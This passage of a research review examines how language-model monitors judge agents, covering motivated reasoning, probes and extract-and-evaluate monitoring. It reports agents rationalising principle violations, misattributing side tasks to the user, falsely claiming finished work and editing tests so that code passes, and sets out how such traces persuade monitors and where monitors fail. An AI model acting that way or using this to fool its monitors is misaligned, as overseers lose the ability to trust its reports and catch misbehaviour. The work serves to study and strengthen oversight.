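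The setting with harmful requests differs slightly, because the system prompt during training already called the model a "helpful and harmless assistant". A trace that explained why a harmful request was acceptable might have made the model more likely to comply and so earn a reward. The model may therefore have had some practice at justification during training in this setting, even though the score didn't depend on how convincing the justification was.

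Cox and colleagues give separate evidence that a model can invent support for an answer without being rewarded for it. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations just before it answered yes and just before it answered no, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it was writing. This often reversed the final answer, and the model's reasoning sometimes changed to match. For example, a model that had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi instead wrote that he was a basketball player, which led logically to the wrong answer.

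In other cases, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so an internal push towards an answer doesn't always produce a matching argument. Strong pushes also made the reasoning incoherent. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, they could rarely reverse its answers. The experiment shows that an answer the model already holds can lead it to give false support, but it can't show how often this happens when no one interferes.

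The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Howe and Carroll credit *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) with first showing that training on misaligned data can harm a model's later reasoning. That study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and isn't scored on its own attempts. After training on harmful examples, reasoning models played down dangerous actions in their traces. Howe and Carroll had their model reason throughout training and found the same kind of distortion in choices unrelated to harm, such as the one between the two swords. In both studies, the models had learned a tendency that conflicted with what they were later supposed to do.

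Persuasive text is easier to explain when the reward is a model judge's approval. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models using the scores that other models gave their answers as the reward. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from them kept rising, but their scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, the trained models did well with the reference judge too, but largely by writing answers that won approval without doing what the user had asked.

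When a monitor's verdicts are part of the reward, training directly strengthens whatever convinces the monitor. A developer could avoid this by keeping the verdicts out of the reward. That would not have prevented the justifications in Howe and Carroll's experiment, because the reward there didn't include any monitor's verdict.

### Scoring how genuine the reasoning is

Howe and Carroll tracked the change over training by having another model rate each trace. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, partly because the two other models they tried refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests. The judge read the principles, the user's prompt and the reasoning, then scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (not genuine at all).

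One author checked the judge by scoring 50 cases by hand. The author's and judge's scores matched exactly in 27 cases (54%) and were within one point of each other in 46. The reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.802. Ordinary kappa can't exceed the share of exact matches, so this must be a weighted version that gives credit for near misses. Under one common weighting, a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one.

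The judge is therefore more reliable for an average over many traces than for a single trace, where it differed from the author almost half the time. The check also shows only that the judge applied the author's idea of motivated reasoning. The judge's instructions defined that idea rather broadly, listing lying, jumps in logic and ignoring the principles as signs that reasoning was not genuine. A trace in which the model openly wrote "I'm going to disregard this principle" could therefore receive a poor score even though the model justified nothing.

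In all five settings, the average score rose over the ten rounds, from mostly genuine reasoning to highly motivated reasoning. Genuine reasoning declined closely in step with obedience to the principles. For example, one prompt was a request for ways to get illegal drugs. After one round, the trace described the request as harmful and included a plan to explain the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, the trace contained the argument that the request did not directly violate the principle of harmlessness because it didn't promote hate or harm towards any particular person or group.

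Some of the early scores for motivated reasoning were probably too high. In one setting, a model that had learned to prefer safety was supposed to seek risk. After the first round, it still followed the principles in almost 60% of its responses, but the judge rated only 45% of its traces as mostly genuine or better. At least roughly 15% of the responses must therefore have followed the principles and still received a worse rating. With an earlier version of its instructions, the judge made the opposite error and missed 20% of the motivated reasoning, which the researchers found by using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. False alarms at the start make the rise in motivated reasoning look smaller than it was, but counting plain disobedience as motivated reasoning makes it look larger.

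### Objections to the experiment

The most serious objection is that the main prompt for the choices invited motivated reasoning. The model had to state which option it preferred, then explain how the principles supported that preference. If they conflicted in any way, it had to explain how its choice fulfilled the principles anyway. A person who followed those instructions would also produce a one-sided argument.

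Howe and Carroll acknowledge that asking the model for its preference first increases motivated reasoning, and they also tried a stricter prompt that left out this question and told the model to recommend whatever the principles called for. The model followed the principles more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. Motivated reasoning rose less smoothly than with the main prompt. The test on harmful requests is less open to this objection, because its main prompt never asked for a preference and the model still came to justify complying. Asking for a preference therefore probably exaggerates the effect in the choice tests but doesn't create all of it.

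The experiment also used only one small model, and the researchers ran each training experiment once. With about 60 test prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points, before allowing for differences between training runs. All five settings moved in the same direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the trend, but it could easily explain differences between the settings, such as one model's reasoning deteriorating a round earlier than another's. OpenAI's observation about GPT-6 Astra suggests that much larger models may reason in a similar way, but it doesn't show whether this kind of conflict was the cause.

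The training data were also unrealistic. Every example rewarded behaviour that the later principles opposed, and Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train on such data. They ask whether a model trained on a set with only 5% bad examples would reason badly about 5% of the time or learn to ignore those examples. A coding agent might plausibly be trained on such a mix. Faulty tests might sometimes reward it for changing an expected total, even though its instructions forbid changes to the tests and most of its training favours following those instructions.

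### Finding motivated reasoning in a model's activations

If the argument in a trace is well written but one-sided, the model's activations may be a better place than the text to look for the cause. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Using probes, they could decode the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the trace, especially on easy questions.

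Knowing a model's answer early doesn't show whether something improper led to it. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) used probes to look for an improper influence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a hint that favoured one option. Probes on activations at the end of the trace could identify which option the hint favoured. They could also predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, even when the trace never mentioned it.

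In March 2026, researchers reported broader tests with one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma model. The questions came from MMLU and three other collections that covered science, common sense and algebra. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or an opening line that implied the model had already chosen an answer.

The researchers labelled each response by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint:

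- **Motivated:** the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint.
- **Aligned:** the model chose the hinted option both times.
- **Resistant:** the model did not choose the hinted option.

Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer, and each may come with a respectable argument. The researchers tested whether their probes and a monitor, GPT-5-nano, could distinguish them. The monitor was given the prompt, the full trace, the answer and a description of the hint.

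A probe that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor with the whole trace. A probe that read them at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one case, Qwen3-8B changed its answer to a science question from A to B after a hint in the metadata, then argued for B. The monitor judged that the hint had not driven the answer, but the later probe indicated that it had, with a score of 0.954.

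The early probe also faced a harder test, in which it had to distinguish motivated responses from both aligned and resistant ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which is useful but far from reliable. At 0.65, a motivated response would get a lower score than an unmotivated one about a third of the time. An early probe is attractive in practice because a developer could stop a suspicious response before the model generates a long trace or an agent acts on it.

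Probes trained on activations from the end of the trace identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. They could often do this even when the model had resisted the hint, so a model can represent a hint without following it. For Qwen on MMLU, with an expert's opinion as the hint, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell almost to chance in the middle and recovered to 95% by the end. The researchers think the model may return to the hint as it approaches its answer.

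The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from labelled examples of the same model, question collection and type of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A stronger monitor, or one trained on similar examples, might have narrowed the gap. The probes need access to a model's activations, which developers have for their own models but outside monitors usually don't.

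The definition of motivated reasoning used for the probes is also narrower than Howe and Carroll's. It depends on whether a hint changed the answer, not on whether the trace weighs the reasons fairly. For two of the three hint types, the researchers excluded traces that mentioned the hint, so the results mostly concern reasoning that is both motivated and unfaithful. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the influence came from training, so there was no hint to remove from the prompt. To label those responses the same way, researchers would have to compare the trained model with the version before training, and the two could differ for reasons other than the tendency they were looking for.

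## When the reasoning trace reverses a correct verdict

The probe researchers identified motivated reasoning by removing a hint from the prompt and checking whether the agent's answer changed. Howe and Carroll tested the monitor in a similar way, by removing the agent's reasoning trace and checking whether the monitor's verdict changed.

### Judging the same answer twice

The monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same model the agents had been trained from. It read the principles and the agent's trace and answer, then decided whether the answer followed the spirit of the principles. Howe and Carroll chose a small model to match common practice.

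The researchers then repeated the check without the trace. When an answer breaks the principles, the two readings can turn out in four ways.

| Without the trace | With the trace | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | The violation was plain either way |
| Flagged | Approved | The trace talked the monitor out of a correct verdict |
| Approved | Flagged | The trace exposed a violation that the monitor had missed |
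| Approved | Approved | The monitor could not recognise the violation either way |

Howe and Carroll counted the reversed verdicts (the second row). Suppose the principles require the greatest long-term benefit, and the agent recommends a lesser reward available today. A monitor that sees only the answer flags the mismatch. If the monitor also reads an argument in the trace that today's reward serves the principles after all, it approves the recommendation.

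This test isolates the effect of the trace better than comparing average accuracy does. If a monitor did worse on a later version of the agent, the prompts it judged might have been harder, or it might have misinterpreted the principles. The paired test keeps the answer, the principles and the monitor the same in both readings. A monitor that misinterprets the task will tend to fail both times, and the count excludes those cases. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If the trace makes a monitor miss ten violations it had flagged and flag ten it had missed, its accuracy on violations stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed.

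The number of reversed verdicts rose during training in all five settings. A larger and more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did far better, with the traces misleading it in at most 2 of about 60 cases in each round.

### An argument that convinced the larger model

In one of its rare errors, Gemini approved the agent's choice of the katana over the legendary sword. In its reasoning trace, the agent had first reinterpreted the principle of helpfulness as a duty to meet present needs. It had then played down the principle of value creation, which should have decided the matter, by questioning whether the legendary sword would be worth the wait.

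After these two steps, one principle seems to support the katana and the principle against it seems weak. Each step sounds reasonable by itself, because people discount uncertain future benefits. A monitor that checks whether the agent considered every principle will find that it did. To catch the error, the monitor has to determine which option offers more in the long run and compare that with the recommendation. Gemini worked through the case in writing before giving its verdict and still approved the choice.

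The small monitor's instructions may have encouraged this kind of mistake. They told it to assess adherence to the principles rather than whether the answer was objectively correct, and to reject only clear violations. In two worked examples, an assistant chooses an immediate reward under principles that favour waiting, and only its argument differs. In one, it argues that acting now will lead to better decisions and so to long-term value, and the example verdict calls this reading debatable but accepts it as a good-faith effort. In the other, it says it needs something right now, and the example verdict is a violation.

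A monitor that follows these examples should approve some violations when it can read a good enough argument for them. Without the trace, it can't see how hard the agent tried to apply the principles. Some reversed verdicts may therefore come from the monitor following its instructions rather than misunderstanding the case. A developer could instead tell the monitor to work out which option the principles require and compare it with the agent's answer, without considering the agent's reasons in that comparison. In Xu's experiment on leaked information, a rule about what to compare greatly improved verdicts, so the wording of the instructions could matter here too.

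### More violations produce more reversals

A rising count of reversed verdicts doesn't by itself show that the traces became more persuasive. The count is the product of three quantities:

reversed verdicts = violations × share flagged without the trace × share of those approved with the trace

Only the share of violations on which the trace reverses the verdict measures persuasion. The number of reversed verdicts also depends on how many violations there are, which training increased. After one round, the agent that had learned to prefer safety still followed the opposing principles in almost 60% of its responses, so it broke them on about 24 of 60 prompts. If it broke them on all 60 by the last round, and the trace reversed the verdict on 20% of violations throughout, the number of reversed verdicts would rise from about 5 to 12 even though the traces were no more persuasive.

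Persuasion may well have increased too. Howe and Carroll's judge found more motivated reasoning in the traces as training went on, and a monitor is more likely to excuse a violation when the trace contains arguments for it. But to separate the two causes, researchers would have to report the share of correct flags that the trace reversed in each round.

A low count of reversed verdicts can be a sign of a poor monitor, because a monitor that flags only 10 of 60 violations from the answers alone can't have more than 10 correct verdicts reversed. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, since Gemini was the stronger of the two models, but it would matter in a comparison of several small monitors.

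### What the trace costs and what it gains

Counting reversed verdicts measures only the harm that the trace does. The table shows an invented example in which the monitor judges the same 60 violations with and without the trace.

| | Flagged with the trace | Approved with the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged without the trace** | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| **Approved without the trace** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
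| **Total** | 38 | 22 | 60 |

When the monitor sees the reasoning trace, it misses 12 violations it had flagged without the trace and flags 5 it had missed. It therefore catches 7 fewer violations, and its catch rate falls from 75% to 63%. The 12 reversed verdicts alone are not enough to determine the net effect. The monitor missed 15 violations without the trace, so it could have newly flagged anywhere from 0 to 15 with it. The net effect could then have been anything from a loss of 12 flags to a gain of 3.

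In other experiments, reading the trace often helps monitors. When METR let its monitors read GPT-5's trace, their average catch rate on successful side tasks rose from 52% to 80%. The trace may have reversed some correct verdicts there too, but if so, it led monitors to catch many more side tasks than it led them to miss. Whether the trace helps probably depends on how much the monitor can see without it. When the agent chooses between two options, its recommendation already reveals the violation, and the trace can add little except reasons to excuse it. The trace has more to add when the agent does a side task mostly in its reasoning, because its actions then show little of the task.

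The table also leaves out innocent runs, where the trace may help by explaining an unusual answer that would otherwise look wrong. Suppose that reading the trace lowers the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% and the catch rate from 75% to 63%. The monitor's g-mean² is then 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 without the trace and 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.60 with it. By that measure, the trace makes the monitor more lenient but neither better nor worse. A developer could correct for leniency by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but only if the monitor gives a graded score, and Howe and Carroll's small monitor gave only a 0 or 1.

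### How much of the change could be chance

Howe and Carroll report no error bars for these counts. If 12 of 60 verdicts reverse, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 10% to 30%, or 6 to 18 cases. Howe and Carroll also report only a subset of the many training runs and prompts they tried, which makes it harder to judge how typical the results are.

The net effect is even less certain. In the invented example, the trace lowers the catch rate by about 12 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 25 points to a rise of about 1. McNemar's test, which is standard for paired verdicts, uses only the 17 cases in which the verdict changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 10, and the probability would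 drop to about 2%.

These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. The count rose in all five settings, which makes a fluke less likely, but the settings shared one starting model, and two of the three prompt collections supplied two settings each.

A monitor may also change its mind with no help from the trace. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two readings of the same text can end in different verdicts. If a monitor flags a violation with probability *q* each time it reads it, the chance that it flags the violation on one reading and approves it on the next is

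chance of an accidental reversal = *q* × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.75 for every violation, the chance is about 19%, so around 11 of 60 verdicts would appear to reverse by accident, nearly as many as the 12 in the table. About 11 missed violations should also become correct flags by accident, but the table has only 5. An excess of reversals over new correct flags is therefore better evidence of persuasion than the number of reversals alone.

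How many verdicts change by chance also depends on how the monitor's uncertainty is spread across the answers. A monitor that always flags the same 45 violations and always misses the other 15 has the same 75% catch rate, but none of its verdicts would change by chance. Researchers could measure this by having the monitor judge each answer twice without the trace. If 4 of 60 verdicts went from flagged to approved on the repeat, the trace would account for roughly 8 of the 12 reversals.

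Extra text alone could affect the verdict too. Researchers could test this by showing the monitor a neutral passage as long as the trace. If the monitor approved as many violations after reading it as after reading the trace, the agent's arguments would not be the cause.

### What the two monitors show about a capability gap

The small monitor was no weaker than the agent. Both were Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the agent's extra training had changed its preferences more than its general ability. The contrast between Llama and Gemini therefore doesn't show that traces mislead monitors weaker than the agent. If the reversals are real, an agent does not need to be more capable than its monitor to persuade it.

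The shared origin may have made the monitor easier to persuade, since an argument that one copy of a model tends to make may seem sound to another copy. A model of the same size from another developer might have resisted more of these arguments, so testing one as the monitor would help separate the effect of size from that of shared origin.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resisted these traces almost completely, but the comparison doesn't show which of its advantages over the smaller monitor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, mattered. Besides being larger, Gemini comes from another developer, and Howe and Carroll used it with its built-in reasoning switched on, whereas Llama wrote out its analysis only because it was instructed to.

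The contrast also cannot decide between the relative and absolute hypotheses. Gemini was stronger than the agent, so the relative hypothesis predicts that it would do well. But it may also have been competent enough to apply the principles regardless of the agent's strength, as the absolute hypothesis requires. A more informative experiment would keep Gemini as the monitor and give a much stronger agent the same training. If reversals became common, the explanation would be either that the capability gap matters or that the stronger agent's arguments are harder to judge. If reversals stayed rare even when people found the arguments more sophisticated, that would favour the absolute hypothesis. Howe and Carroll say it is unclear whether future leading models will recognise motivated reasoning in agents of similar size.

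Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that a strong monitor can cope with an equally capable agent. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and their agents included the same model. In their outcome-property tests, where the output shows whether the agent misbehaved, they made a moderate effort to find misbehaviour that the monitor had missed. Every miss they found seemed to come from a wrong label, except in one group of tests where the agent lacked the tools or information for a task and some agents claimed to have done it anyway. Such a false claim needs little reasoning, so the trace may contain no sign of it.

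A monitor that is evenly matched with an agent is therefore not always persuaded by its trace. But these agents had not been rewarded in training for doing the opposite of their later instructions, so their traces may have contained fewer justifications for the monitor to resist. The researchers also attribute many of the wrong labels to unclear definitions of misbehaviour, and a persuasive trace has most of its effect in unclear cases.

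Even Gemini's low error rate is uncertain. If a monitor is misled in 2 of 60 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, or about 6% if it is misled in none. A developer relying on such a monitor to catch rare but serious acts would need a much larger test.

### When a persuaded monitor decides what to pass on

A developer might arrange monitors from cheapest to most expensive, with each one passing on only the runs it does not approve. Howe and Carroll suggest that this could make up for the small monitor's weakness, but they point out that a small monitor persuaded by the agent's argument would approve the run instead of passing it on.

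With two monitors, the overall catch rate is

overall catch rate = first monitor's catch rate × second monitor's catch rate on the runs it receives

In the invented example, the first monitor catches 63% of violations when it reads the trace. If the second monitor catches 95% of the violations it receives, the two together catch 60% of all violations. A perfect second monitor would raise that only to 63%.

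A developer could send the strong monitor a random sample of approved runs, which might catch some of the violations that the first monitor missed. The developer could also have the first monitor judge each run twice, once with the trace and once without, and send the strong monitor every run flagged at least once, even if the two verdicts disagree.

To compare these designs, suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour and that the cheap monitor catches the same shares as in the 60-violation example. Each of the two readings has a 5% false alarm rate, and their false alarms are independent. The strong monitor catches 95% of the misbehaving runs it receives.

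| How the cheap monitor selects runs | Runs sent to the strong monitor | Misbehaving runs among them | Caught in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trace | 558 | 63 | 60 |
| With the trace, plus 490 approved runs picked at random | 1,048 | 65 | 62 |
| Without the trace | 570 | 75 | 71 |
| Both ways, if either reading flags the run | 1,048 | 83 | 79 |

The random audit and the double reading send the strong monitor the same number of runs, but the audit catches 2 more misbehaving runs than the basic design and the double reading catches 19 more. Disagreement between the readings is a much better way to find misbehaviour than random selection. Nearly all the runs the audit selects are innocent, because only 37 of the 9,442 runs that the cheap monitor approved involve misbehaviour.

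The double reading requires the cheap monitor to read all 10,000 runs a second time, though this reading is shorter because it omits the trace. If both readings tend to raise false alarms on the same innocent runs, the strong monitor receives fewer than 1,048 runs.

The 95% catch rate may be too optimistic for the disputed runs. About 20 of the 83 misbehaving runs reach the strong monitor only because the cheap monitor flagged them without the trace and approved them with it. These runs have the most persuasive traces, and the strong monitor might accept some of the same arguments, as Gemini did with the katana. If it caught only half of those 20, the total number caught would drop from 79 to about 70. A developer could have the strong monitor judge disputed runs both with and without the trace, or send them to a person.

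Random audits are still useful because both readings can miss the same violation. In the invented example, both miss 10 of the 60 violations, or about 17 of the 100 misbehaving runs. Because the readings agree in these cases, the developer would find them only by checking some runs that both approved.

An audit can also estimate how much the cheap monitor misses, but only roughly when misbehaviour is rare. If an audit of 490 of the 9,442 approved runs finds 2 violations, the total could be anywhere from about 5 to 140. A developer who wants a useful estimate would need a larger sample, or could plant known violations among the runs and count how many the cheap monitor approves.

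### Misleading text in the final answer

Withholding the trace protects a monitor only if the persuasive text is in the trace. While monitoring the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI found a few cases where text in the agent's final response misled the monitors. Guan and colleagues report that this text seemed likely to be aimed at a reward model, a model that scores responses during training.

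Such text could appear even if the agent was never trained against the monitor. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses that describe the work as complete and carefully checked, training will make such descriptions more common, whether or not they are true. A monitor may find them convincing for the same reasons the reward model did. In the invoice example, the agent might report that it had confirmed the correct total by hand before updating the test. A monitor that sees only actions and answers would still read that claim along with the edit.

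The observation is anecdotal. Guan and colleagues don't say how many cases they found or how many runs they monitored, so we can't tell from this observation how often final responses mislead a monitor. In their systematic tests, access to the trace still helped monitors on average.

The researchers suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the record, and studying how far the monitors' errors are anti-correlated, meaning that one tends to catch what the other misses. In the invented example, the cheap monitor misses 22 of 60 violations with the trace and 15 without it. How many it misses both ways depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

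| Relation between the errors | Missed both ways | Flagged by at least one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every miss without the trace is also a miss with it | 15 | 75% |
| As in the example | 10 | 83% |
| Independent | 5.5 on average | 91% |
| No overlap | 0 | 100% |

Each reading's catch rate is the same in every row. Two mediocre readings can therefore work well together if they fail on different runs, but a second good reading adds little if it fails on the same runs as the first.

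A misleading final answer would tend to cause the same error in both readings, because the monitor sees that answer with or without the trace. It would then approve the run both times, and without a disagreement the run would never reach the strong monitor. For a coding agent, a developer could add a reading that leaves out the agent's closing message and shows only the edits, the commands and their results. In the invoice example, that reading would include the changed total but not the agent's claim to have checked it.

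## Why showing a monitor more of the reasoning can lower its accuracy

Leaving out an agent's closing message is a simple way to filter what a monitor reads. In January 2026, researchers reported a broader test of filtering, in which the monitor did best in most comparisons when it read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. The selection included parts of the reasoning trace, however, and monitors that saw none of the trace usually did worst.

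### Four versions of the same run

The researchers used three sets of tasks. In SHADE-Arena, the agent works as a personal assistant over many steps. In MLE-Sabotage, it does machine-learning engineering, and in BigCodeBench-Sabotage, it solves a programming problem in one step. Only some runs included a side task. The researchers scored the monitors with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false alarm rates.

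| Version | What the monitor reads before it gives a score |
|---|---|
| Actions only | The agent's tool calls |
| Trace only | Everything else the agent wrote |
| Full transcript | Both |
| Extract and evaluate | The task description and excerpts that another monitor picked from the full transcript |

Extract-and-evaluate gave the best results in seven of the eight pairings of a monitor with a set of tasks. The exception was SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, where the full transcript worked best. Showing the monitor only the actions gave the worst results in five pairings.

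In those five pairings, the monitor did better with the actions and the whole trace than with the actions alone. Adding the trace can therefore have lowered accuracy in at most three of the eight pairings. The study supports selecting parts of the trace, but hiding all of it would usually have been the worst of the four versions.

The eight pairings appear to combine two monitors with four sets of runs, so they are not independent tests. The researchers split the programming runs into two sets by whether the agent's reasoning mode was on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the agent in every run.

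### When a monitor mistakes the side task for an assignment

The researchers read transcripts to find out why the monitor did worse with the full reasoning than with excerpts. The agents were often open about the side task and sometimes quoted it in their traces. Even so, the monitor often concluded that the user had asked for the extra work, although it could see the user's full instructions.

Suppose the invoice agent writes, "The ticket also asks me to change the test to match the code." A monitor could check the ticket and find no such request. If it believes the agent instead, it will conclude that the agent was following instructions when it edited the test, and trust it more for being open about the edit.

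The same research group, Aether, had noticed this error in earlier work. *Extract-and-Evaluate Monitoring Can Significantly Enhance CoT Monitor Performance (Research Note)* describes monitors that quoted incriminating passages and then gave the run a very low suspicion score. To fix this, the group showed the monitor the agent's instructions, without the part about the side task, and asked it to look for deviations, which helped a little. The group also tried asking for the quotes before the score instead of after, which made almost no difference.

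Anwar and colleagues prove that a reasoning trace can't make an ideal monitor less accurate, because an ideal monitor gives every sentence the right weight. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the monitor's own errors. The researchers count monitors that are misled by rationalisations as an example of the elicitation gap.

A monitor's verdict can change greatly when it wrongly takes something to be legitimate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had monitors look for errors in written solutions to hard physics problems. For 82 solutions with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, they told the monitors that the wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer.

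The solutions stayed the same, so their length can't explain the drop. All seven monitors became more lenient, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But the false information came from the researchers, whom the monitors had good reason to trust. A monitor should be more sceptical of an agent's claims about what the user wanted.

This mistake may also be less common in practice than in the January experiments. The researchers had assigned the agents their side tasks in a part of the prompt that the monitor didn't see, so a trace that described the side task as an assignment was accurate. An agent that misbehaves on its own initiative has no assignment to quote, so its trace might instead contain arguments for the act, like those in Howe and Carroll's experiment.

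### When the evidence gets lost in a long transcript

The excerpts are also much shorter than the transcript, so length could be the real cause. A monitor that reads 30,000 tokens may overlook the sentence that matters, or fail to connect it with instructions it read at the start.

A longer input can make a model less accurate even when the model finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out the relevant text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text, though GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points.

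This makes Aether's observation harder to interpret. A monitor that quotes the incriminating passage and then gives a low score may have accepted the agent's justification, or it may have reasoned badly about the passage because the input was long.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors have trouble with long transcripts even when these contain none of the agent's reasoning. The monitors saw only the agent's actions and the results, in pairs of bank-transfer transcripts that were identical except that one contained a violation. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with unrelated searches of emails and files. Beyond 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave transcripts with and without the violation almost the same average score.

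The monitors in that study tended to become too suspicious of innocent runs. This can lower the catch rate, just as accepting a misbehaving agent's justification can. If innocent runs receive high scores, the researchers have to raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 1%, and some misbehaving runs then fall below it.

Stronger monitors have the same weakness when transcripts are longer. In another set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before them. Reminders throughout the transcript helped the monitors find the more obvious actions, and longer reasoning usually helped too.

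The transcripts in the January study were far shorter, between about 1,000 and 40,000 tokens. Filtering helped most on the single-step programming problems and worked least well on SHADE-Arena, which has long transcripts. If length were the main problem in that study, filtering should have helped most on the longest transcripts. The results therefore favour the justification explanation, although it is also harder to pick good excerpts from longer transcripts.

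One comparison from the study had the opposite result. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and showed monitors only the text it wrote, without its tool calls. On the side tasks that were hardest to detect, the monitors caught 20.0% of runs with reasoning on and 61.7% with it off. The transcripts were about a tenth as long with reasoning off, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to signs of misbehaviour being easier to find in a short text. They also found that innocent runs received unusually low scores when reasoning was off, which allows a lower threshold for flagging a run. But a shorter text also has less room for justifications, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the signs being easier to find.

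Good filtering reversed the order. In all four comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the Claude and DeepSeek models, the best monitoring method for the reasoning version beat the best one for the non-reasoning version. The longer traces contained more useful evidence, but the monitors could use it only with filtering.

### A test that would separate the two explanations

Extract-and-evaluate removes most of the justifications and most of the text at once, so we can't tell from its success whether the justifications or the length lowered the monitor's accuracy. A better experiment would vary the two separately. Researchers could make a short and a long version of each transcript, then make a copy of each version with the agent's justifications replaced by neutral text of the same length, such as a description of what a function does. All four versions would keep the agent's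 statements of what it is doing, because those statements are evidence.

The catch rates below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| Version of the transcript | If justifications are the cause | If length is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with justifications | 50% | 70% |
| Short, with neutral text | 70% | 70% |
| Long, with justifications | 50% | 50% |
| Long, with neutral text | 70% | 50% |

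If both causes matter, the monitor should be least accurate on the long version with justifications and most accurate on the short version with neutral text. The researchers would have to edit the innocent runs in the same way and set a separate threshold for each version. Otherwise, if the monitor gave all long transcripts higher suspicion scores, that could look like a better catch rate.

A smaller edit to the reasoning would test the mistaken-assignment idea directly. In one version, the invoice agent writes that the ticket also asks it to change the expected total. In the other, it writes that it has also decided to change the expected total. The sentences are about equally long and both disclose the change to the total, but only the first attributes the decision to the user. If monitors flagged the second version more often, the false attribution would be at least part of the problem.

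In an experiment on ordinary wrong answers, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning behind an answer. This made the reasoning longer and less fluent, and nearly all the LLM judges became more likely to reject the answer. They rejected it even more often when the inserted facts were false. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't automatically make a judge more lenient, and fluency seems to matter more than length.

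### Using one monitor to select and another to judge

In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, an extractor model reads the full transcript, reasons about whether anything in it is suspicious, and copies out the passages that support its view. An evaluator model then reads only those passages and the description of the agent's main task, and gives the suspicion score. In the first version Aether tested, the extractor had to supply at least five quotes. It also gave its own score, which the evaluator never saw.

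The evaluator has no information that the extractor lacked, but it starts fresh and sees the task beside a few odd passages, with little of the agent's explanation for them. This makes it easier to notice that the passages don't fit the task, even when the excerpts include some of the agent's justifications.

In the January study, the researchers tested the method on programming runs from five reasoning models, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and evaluator. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method's catch rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method's, and 19.9 points higher on the side tasks that were hardest to detect. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved misbehaviour, a developer would catch about 17 more of them than with the next-best method, with 99 false alarms in either case.

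With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the gains rose to 31.5 and 39 points. The other methods used only the smaller model, so some of this improvement comes from a better judge rather than from filtering. The improvement is still cheap because the stronger model reads so little. Suppose a transcript has 8,000 tokens, the excerpts and task description have 700, and each token costs one unit with the smaller model and ten with the stronger one. Reading the whole transcript with the stronger model would cost 80,000 units. Having the smaller model read the transcript and the stronger model read only the excerpts and task description would cost 15,000.

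The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. In an earlier note, based on an earlier set of runs on similar programming problems, Aether first reported an overall gain of 23.7 points with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, then found a bug in its code and corrected the figure to 12.0. On side tasks that were easy to detect from the actions, the corrected result was slightly worse than the best existing method's. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the corrected overall gain was 27.3 points.

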